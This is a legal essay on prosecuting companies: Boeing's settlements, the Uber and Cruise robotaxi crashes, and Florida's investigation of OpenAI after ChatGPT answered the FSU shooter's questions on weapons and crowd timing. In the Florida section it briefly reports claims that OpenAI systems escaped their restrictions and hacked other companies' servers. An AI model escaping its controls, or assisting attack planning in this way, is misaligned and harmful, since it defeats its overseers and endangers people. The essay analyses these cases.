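Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement on the day prosecutors charged it. It admitted the facts, agreed to pay and promised to behave better for three years, and in return prosecutors would later drop the charge. If Boeing broke its promises, prosecutors could take it to trial and use its admissions as evidence. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors usually file no charge, so no judge is involved.

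American prosecutors often settle with large companies in this way, as they later did with the robotaxi company Cruise. Settling gets prosecutors money and reforms quickly, without the risk of losing at trial or causing the kind of collateral damage that followed Arthur Andersen's conviction. Boeing is one of the Pentagon's main suppliers, and a conviction could have put its government contracts at risk. One objection is that a rich company can buy its way out of a conviction in private negotiations. Courts do little to prevent this. In Boeing's case, federal appeal judges ruled that they had no power to review the substance of a deferred prosecution agreement.

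The 2021 agreement cost Boeing about $2.5 billion. According to FlightGlobal, this included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. Most of the money went to Boeing's own customers, who had lost business while regulators grounded the MAX, and who could have claimed compensation anyway.

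The families had no say in the agreement. When a representative contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. The department later apologised and blamed a "miscommunication". O'Connor found that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families, but concluded that he could not change the agreement.

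On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing had failed to set up and enforce a proper programme for preventing fraud. This failure, rather than the blowout, was the official ground for declaring the breach.

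Instead of going to trial, prosecutors negotiated a deal in which Boeing would plead guilty, go on probation and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He set a trial date, but in May 2025, before the trial began, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge.

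This second agreement required Boeing to spend about $1.1 billion: another $243.6 million penalty, another $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing did not have to plead guilty, and it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. It therefore avoided a conviction again despite having broken the first agreement, and a company that expects the same treatment has less reason to comply with such an agreement.

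### The judge who disagreed and dismissed the case

Prosecutors gave several reasons for dropping the charge. They said the agreement would bring immediate benefits and a guaranteed result, while a jury might acquit Boeing, as another jury had acquitted one of its technical pilots. Boeing might also deny that it had broken the first agreement, and prosecutors thought its compliance programme had improved. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the Justice Department, the families of 110 victims either supported settling the case before trial or did not oppose the agreement.

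Other families objected strongly, arguing that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the penalty was below the legal maximum, and that nobody independent would check whether the company had changed. They also said that the time limit for charging Boeing had expired, so prosecutors could do nothing if it broke its word again. They complained that the Justice Department had signed a binding agreement before asking for the judge's permission, which left him little to decide.

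O'Connor agreed with much of this in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), issued on 6 November. He called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because the government had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and its chief legal officer. The technical pilot's acquittal did not worry him either, because the pilot's defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's culture, and the case against Boeing was about that culture. O'Connor also pointed out that only a year earlier the government had called an independent monitor essential because Boeing could not fix itself, but it now trusted Boeing to do so with a consultant the company had picked. He concluded that the agreement did not do enough to protect people who fly.

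The judge still dismissed the charge. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a case, but appeal courts have left judges very little room to refuse. A judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith, and can refuse only on evidence of a motive such as a bribe, a personal dislike of the victim or a wish to attend a party, not because the decision seems bad. This limit is sensible in principle, because a judge who could force prosecutors to continue would partly be acting as a prosecutor. But it meant that nobody outside the Justice Department could stop the agreement, even after a judge had found its main justification hollow.

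The families took the case to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and lost on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). Three judges ruled that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. They also held that a video call with the families in May 2025 was enough consultation on the second agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself.

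Cassell calls this a bait-and-switch, because the same court told the families in 2023 that it was too early to challenge the first agreement and in 2026 that it was too late. His complaint seems justified, since the families could not have obtained a remedy at any point between the two rulings. In a holding that may help the public, the judges also said that prosecutors can still revive the old charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, because the time limit had not expired when the two sides signed it.

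In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets companies escape through a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported on 26 May, five days after the Paris judgment, that the court had refused.

### A verdict or a large payment

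The American case produced far more money than the French one. Boeing's two criminal penalties total $487.2 million, or about $1.4 million for each person who died, while the two French fines total about €2,000 per death. The two American agreements also provide $944.5 million for the families of the 346 victims, an average of $2.7 million per victim. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from the second fund were about to begin in September 2026.

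Families can also collect civil damages. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Juries in these trials decide only how much compensation to award, not what Boeing did wrong, because in 2021 the company accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash and the families gave up punitive damages in return.

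The French families received much less from the criminal case, but two courts heard the evidence in public, and one of them found the companies guilty of causing the deaths. Boeing's admission is narrower, covering only what two employees told the FAA, in wording its lawyers negotiated with prosecutors. When the families had Boeing brought before a judge in January 2023, the company pleaded not guilty to the conspiracy it had already admitted, because a guilty plea would have defeated the purpose of the agreement.

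Companies appear to care about convictions even when the fine is tiny. Airbus and Air France must have spent many times the €225,000 fine on lawyers, and they are still appealing. Ford did much the same over a possible fine of $30,000. Companies do this partly to protect themselves in civil cases, but reputation surely matters too. Boeing agreed to pay $1.1 billion when it faced a trial it would very probably have lost. If companies pay because they fear conviction, then prosecutors who settle are giving up their strongest threat in exchange for money. They may get a good deal, as they arguably did in 2021, but the threat weakens if every large company expects to be able to settle.

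The two charges also discourage different things. Boeing was charged with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and would have committed no crime by letting one sensor control the tail if its employees had described the system accurately. The threat of a fraud charge gives a manufacturer a good reason to be honest with its regulator, and an honest description might well have led the FAA to demand changes. But that threat does nothing when the regulator hears the truth and approves a dangerous design anyway, or when the people who deal with the regulator don't know about the danger. The French court treated that kind of ignorance as part of the offence. It found Air France guilty partly because the airline had not learned from its own crews' reports of icing.

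## Self-driving test cars: why Uber was not charged and Cruise was

Uber's self-driving test cars carried employees who had to be ready to take over without warning, much as the pilots of Flight 447 had to take over from their autopilot. On 18 March 2018 one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors cleared Uber and charged the employee in the driver's seat. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Prosecutors charged Cruise, but only over what it told a regulator about the accident.

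### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system. Just before 10 p.m., the car was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at about 44 miles per hour in a 45 zone, with only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, inside. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timings below come from the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

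| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between those two predictions |
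| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She braked after the impact.

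The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly as she walked steadily across the road, each time treating her as a new object with no history. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

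Uber's engineers added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system held off hard braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not tell the operator that the wait had started. If braking within Uber's limits could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would only sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

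That second probably mattered a great deal. When it began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police tests found that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which works out to a stopping distance of about 68 feet from 43 miles per hour. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

### The protection Uber had removed

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her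 at less than 10 miles per hour.

Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise was still using two people per car.

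A camera faced the remaining operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. From those they did review between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager, so the head of operations managed safety alongside other duties.

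Uber fixed much of this within nine months. By December 2018 it had moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also calculated that its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

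### The company cleared, the operator charged

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons. The NTSB published its full findings eight months later.

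Polk then sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider charges against Vasquez, reasoning that clearing Uber had removed the conflict. That view was narrow, because Uber still had a strong interest in who got the blame.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Streaming service records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also blamed Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine, and Arizona's transport department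 for poor oversight of testing.

Vasquez's lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. In Kratter and Morrison's *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that the phone she kept looking at was not the one playing the show, and that the prosecutors had compared her with an ordinary driver instead of a reasonable person monitoring an automated car. They also said she did not know that Uber's software ignored jaywalkers or that the company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

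The motion also questioned whether anyone could have stopped in time. After watching the car's video, Tempe's police chief had said soon after the crash that either a human or a computer would have found it difficult to avoid Herzberg. But the video made the road look darker than it was. Polk's letter had warned that the video was probably inaccurate, and NTSB investigators who went to the site at night found the street lighting good enough to see her. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

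No jury considered these arguments, because Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the conviction could drop from a felony to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

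### Could a prosecutor have convicted Uber?

In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024), the legal scholar Helen Stamp argues that Arizona should have prosecuted Uber for negligent homicide. She points out that the state's legislature and courts have consistently supported punishing companies for this crime. A prosecutor would have had to prove that Uber's failure to recognise a serious risk caused the death, and that this failure was a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. Under Arizona law, the prosecutor would also have had to link the conduct to the people in charge, for example by showing that directors or senior managers recklessly tolerated it.

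Uber's lawyers would have argued that Vasquez caused the death. But a death can have more than one legal cause, and a prosecutor could have answered fairly directly by pointing to the disabled brake. The French judges in the Flight 447 case had to estimate what better-trained pilots would have done, whereas here the main question was what a machine would have done. The defence could have objected that Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, that Volvo had an interest in the result, and that its pedestrian braking was meant to work only up to 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed. However, the British firm Thatcham Research tested the same model on a track at the Uber car's speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

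It would have been harder to prove that Uber's other failings caused Herzberg's death. A second operator might have noticed her, but might instead have been looking at a laptop. It is even less clear what difference a safety department would have made that night.

"Gross deviation" would probably have been the harder element to prove. Uber had a technical reason for most of its choices, and few rules governed how to test a self-driving car. Arizona did not make developers apply for permission or submit a safety plan, and federal guidance was voluntary. Without an established standard of care, a jury could not easily have judged how far Uber had deviated.

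Uber knew, however, that its test cars would meet jaywalkers. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies to prepare them for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them on the road. Yet the company tested software that did not allow for jaywalkers, on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* describes a leaked email suggesting that Uber's executives had ignored detailed warnings from their own safety staff. Proof of this in court would have been the best evidence that senior managers tolerated the risk.

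Uber's best defence was that it had put a trained person in the car because the software was unfinished. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training. The rules required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot over the brake, and banned phones. Phillip Morgan wrote in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities* that it was unlikely anyone at Uber apart from the driver had committed a crime.

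But people supervise automation badly, and research finds that they get worse at it as the machine gets more reliable. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber already had its own evidence of the problem, because it had caught 18 operators using their phones. A company that knows this, removes the second operator and still rarely checks the recordings has a weak claim that it reasonably relied on the remaining operator.

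Polk's phrase "no basis" therefore seems too strong. Uber might well have won at trial, since each of its decisions looks defensible on its own. But together they left one bored person as almost the only protection for anyone crossing the road, and a jury could reasonably have called that a gross deviation.

### The person nearest the machine

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that built it.

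If the streaming records mean what they seem to mean, Vasquez neglected the main task Uber paid her for. But critics object that she was the only one prosecuted. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety campaigners feared charging only her would let off her employer, the carmaker and the people who designed the road. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman complain that prosecutors in both her case and a Tesla driver's ignored how predictably people stop paying attention to automation.

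Herzberg's family could have used Vasquez's negligence to make Uber, her employer, pay damages in a civil suit, but Vasquez's guilt did not make Uber guilty of a crime. Uber might not have been criminally liable for her conduct even under the broad federal rule from the 1909 railroad case, because that rule requires the employee to have meant to benefit the employer, and Uber gained nothing from an operator who wasn't watching the road.

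This gives companies a bad incentive. If prosecutors charge only the operator, a company can protect itself from criminal charges by hiring one for an hourly wage, even if it knows that operators often stop watching. The threat of damages should counter this incentive, but Uber settled with the family within ten days. Kratter and Morrison suspect that it settled to keep its internal records out of court. That would be a normal reason to settle, but they offer no direct proof. They also say that Tempe police relied on Uber's help throughout the investigation because the police did not understand its technology.

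Uber did suffer other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May.

### What Cruise left out of its report

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red light, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside to monitor it. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have stayed stopped and got out to look.

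Companies have to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees summarised the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but a technical problem prevented that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that again left out the dragging, although the report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but it never corrected the report, and a further report ten days after the accident did not correct the omission either.

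In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on the programme every year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement within three years. They gave the company credit for investigating itself, publishing the results and parting with the employees responsible.

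Cruise could have argued at trial that a company trying to hide the dragging would not have sent the regulator a video of it. But testing that argument might have taken years, and the company badly needed to regain regulators' trust.

As with Boeing's fraud charge, the alleged crime was the deception, not the injury. One more sentence in the report would have made this prosecution impossible, even though the car would have harmed the woman in the same way. Charging Cruise over the injury would have been much harder. Another driver had hit her first, federal prosecutors have little authority over ordinary street accidents, and a state prosecutor would have had to prove that the software's failure to notice a person under the car amounted to criminal carelessness. Charging Cruise over the false report avoided these problems, but such a charge gives a company hardly any reason to fit a sensor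 under the car.

The fines totaled $2 million, which was small for a company of this kind. NHTSA had already imposed $1.5 million of that as a civil penalty in September 2024 for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more. California had only recently allowed the company to charge for driverless rides. About three weeks after the accident, the state withdrew its permission to run driverless cars, and Cruise stopped all operations. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. The accident was not the only reason, but it was hard to justify funding a company that could not carry passengers.

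### Crimes that need a driver

If the Cruise car had killed the woman, prosecutors would have had no safety driver to charge, as they had Vasquez in the Uber case. Australia's traffic laws, like New Zealand's, are written for human drivers. Charles Darwin University's *But officer, I wasn’t driving!* reports that most Australian powers to stop a vehicle require a human driver. South Australia's law defines a driver as a "person" and lets an officer order that person to stop. California has partly addressed the problem for minor offences. Since July 2026, its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but this is not a criminal charge.

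Some cars fall between the two situations. A "Level 3" car lets the person in the driver's seat read or watch a video, as long as they can take over when it alerts them. Widen and Koopman note that an international standard used in Europe allows ten seconds to take over, but that no American state had adopted it as of August 2023. A court could still convict the person for what the car did while they were reading, because the manufacturer's promises do not bind the court. Widen and Koopman wanted legislatures to settle the open question of whether, if the person is not responsible, the manufacturer is, for example when its car runs a red light and kills someone.

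General homicide laws do not require a driver, so a prosecutor could use them against a robotaxi company. Without a safety driver, the company is the obvious defendant, but it is no easier to convict. The prosecutor would have to prove causation and a gross deviation from reasonable care, which were never tested against Uber because it was not charged, and would have no phone records or video of a distracted employee to show a jury.

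In *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, Stamp argues that rules that apply before a car goes on the road are likely to work better than punishing companies afterwards, partly because authorities that depend on a technology company are reluctant to act against it. Her model is Britain's approval system for self-driving vehicles, which also creates offences for the companies behind them. In 2019 the NTSB recommended a simpler system to Arizona, in which developers would apply for permission to test and explain how they would deal with crash risks and inattentive operators, and experts would review the plan. If Uber had promised in such a plan to keep two people in each car or to check the recordings every week, a prosecutor could have shown the jury what it had failed to do.

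## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Unlike the Uber and Cruise cars, which hit people, the chatbot in the Florida State University (FSU) case had only answered questions. On 17 April 2025 a gunman opened fire at the student union in Tallahassee, killing Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounding five or six other people (accounts differ). Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner, and investigators obtained his conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating whether OpenAI was itself guilty of a crime.

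As of early December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there. Ikner's murder trial will not start until 8 June 2027, WTXL reports, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

### What ChatGPT told the accused

According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, Uthmeier said Ikner asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when he would find the most people on campus. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT also advised him on a location and on whether a gun would be useful at short range.

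Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI and quotes some of ChatGPT's answers in her *Complaint* (2026). When Ikner asked about the student union's busiest hours, ChatGPT named weekday lunchtimes and added that Friday evenings were lively too. The shooting began just before noon on a Thursday. Joshi says that Ikner also asked how many deaths would make the national news, and that ChatGPT gave a rough number. Over several months he had talked to it about loneliness, suicide and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice gave its standard suicide hotline response, but it never flagged the conversations for a human to review.

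OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. She added that the company had shared information with the police and was still cooperating (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

Most of the answers look harmless on their own. Someone who asks when the student union is busy may only want to avoid a queue. The case against OpenAI depends on reading the questions together, which ChatGPT could have done but apparently did not.

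### The investigation and the lawsuits

Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April 2026. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organisation charts for three dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Prosecutors would need these records to find people whose decisions they could attribute to the company. Uthmeier said they would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", but admitted he was unsure whether OpenAI could be criminally liable.

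On 1 June the state also sued OpenAI for damages and civil penalties. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses them of negligence, misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, collecting data from children and selling a defective product. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

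Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He based the request partly on incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their restrictions and hacked other companies' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The order could change OpenAI's behaviour far more than a fine would. But it would cover much more than the shooting, and it would let a Florida judge decide what a California company may research.

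Victims are suing separately in federal court. In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of their suits. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone else uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In an earlier motion, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the October motions.

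### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The Florida Attorney General's Office mentioned this rule when it announced the investigation but left out intent, the hardest element to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen and must have said or done something meant to assist it. Knowing that a crime is likely is not enough, although a jury can infer intent from what the helper knew.

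If human assistants had given the same answers, and a different one had taken each question, probably none of them would be guilty of anything. A single assistant who had followed the conversation for months would be in much more trouble. A jury might conclude that someone who had heard Ikner ask about school shootings and news coverage, and then told him when the building was full, wanted the shooting to happen. It might also conclude that the assistant answered every question without thinking about why he asked, which would be appalling but not murder. So a person in ChatGPT's position might well face charges, as Uthmeier said, but a conviction would be much less certain.

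OpenAI can also point to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court decision. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had offered the same service to everyone and had no particular connection to the attack. That was a civil case under a federal statute, so it does not bind a Florida criminal court. ChatGPT also did more than host posts, since it wrote answers to one man's questions. But OpenAI will certainly rely on the comparison, because it offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

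### A company that knew nothing

Even the broad American attribution rule requires a guilty employee. If nobody reviewed Ikner's conversations, no employee knew that he existed, let alone intended to help him. The company would then have had no knowledge in law, even though its computers had stored every word. ChatGPT cannot take the place of the guilty employee, because criminal law does not recognise a program as having a mind.

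OpenAI employees apparently knew much more before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's posts months earlier and that staff considered calling the police, but the company decided against it (Michigan Public). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were at the school filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in September. A prosecutor still could not easily prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen, but the plaintiffs can point to particular people who saw a warning and decided how to respond.

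A rule that depends on what employees knew therefore discourages an AI company from paying people to read worrying conversations, since those people could become witnesses against it and the company would stay innocent if nobody looked. The ferry company's directors in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case benefited from ignorance in much the same way.

### Adding up what employees knew

A court could try to solve the problem by pooling employees' knowledge. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and the appeal court approved that instruction.

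If one OpenAI engineer knew that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, and a researcher knew that violent people had used chatbots to plan attacks, together they would have known that the product might help a killer. But they still would not have known about Ikner, and combining their knowledge would not show that anyone intended a murder. Pooling employees' knowledge also disadvantages large companies, because among thousands of employees somebody has usually heard of almost every risk. The company would then "know" things that nobody there could have put together. Some American courts have refused to pool employees' knowledge for crimes that require intent or deliberate deception.

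### Carelessness in the design

Prosecutors could avoid the question of intent by charging manslaughter instead of murder. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which roughly means a reckless disregard for human life. The trial would then focus on how OpenAI built and tested ChatGPT rather than on what anyone knew about Ikner.

Florida has tried something similar before. In 1999 prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with murder and manslaughter over the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, which killed 110 people after oxygen generators caught fire in the cargo hold. They did not claim that anyone at SabreTech intended the crash. Two years later they dropped the homicide charges, and the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste.

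The state's civil suit already contains much of the case a prosecutor would make. It alleges that OpenAI was grossly negligent because it ignored its own scientists' warnings and Altman released ChatGPT-4o without enough safety review. A prosecutor would have to prove such claims beyond reasonable doubt, and also prove that the carelessness caused two deaths. Ikner was a student at FSU and had little need of ChatGPT to learn that the student union is busy at lunchtime. The argument that ChatGPT should have raised the alarm is stronger, because a police visit might have stopped the attack.

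No established standard says when a chatbot company should alert the police, and it is hard to identify dangerous users accurately. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and 30 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nearly all of the 30 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent users would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Reporting all of those people to the police would be absurd. Paying staff to read the flagged conversations first would be affordable. At $10 per user, it would cost about $3 million, while OpenAI takes in about $2 billion a month, according to Joshi's *Complaint*. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because employees would be reading the private conversations of 300,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Many people might accept that to prevent a shooting, but it would be strange to have a jury decide the question.

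### Treating the program as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis makes the more radical proposal that a company should answer for some of its algorithms just as it answers for its employees. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and substantially benefits from it. He worries that companies will otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

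OpenAI trains ChatGPT and earns money from it, so ChatGPT would probably count. But the rule about employees makes a company responsible for an employee's guilty mind, and a court would have to decide what a guilty mind is in a program. It could judge by behaviour, as juries do with people, and ask what a human who wrote those answers must have been thinking. The evidence against ChatGPT would then be about as strong as the evidence against the imaginary human assistant. That evidence is stronger on knowledge than on intent, because recommending a therapist and later explaining how a shotgun works does not suggest a plan.

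Critics could also object that the proposal would convict a company when no human did anything blameworthy, even if the company had taken every sensible precaution. But companies can already be convicted despite such precautions when a human employee commits a crime, so the objection is to the American rule itself. A harder problem is that ChatGPT was working for Ikner as much as for OpenAI. Unlike a human adviser, who chooses which clients to help, a chatbot is available to anyone who opens the app. Diamantis's idea fits a program that sets prices or approves loans for its owner much better than one that strangers use for their own purposes.

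### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much speech about violence, including factual information that a criminal might use. OpenAI raised this defence against Joshi, who replied in October that the amendment could not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a book of instructions for contract killers. A reader followed it and murdered three people. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, but the families would have had a much harder case if the publisher had not agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

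A charge of aiding murder is easier to reconcile with free speech because it requires intent, but there is little evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to help with a murder. A charge of careless design doesn't require intent, but a conviction would punish the company for giving true answers that it did not mean as help with a crime. Prosecutors might avoid this problem by concentrating on ChatGPT's failure to alert anyone, which is easier to describe as conduct than as speech.

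Section 230, a federal law, could also hinder a state prosecution. It protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and its exception for criminal cases covers only federal crimes. Joshi argues that it does not protect OpenAI because ChatGPT generates its own answers. That seems right, since Ikner wrote the questions and nobody outside OpenAI wrote the replies.

### Is a chatbot a product?

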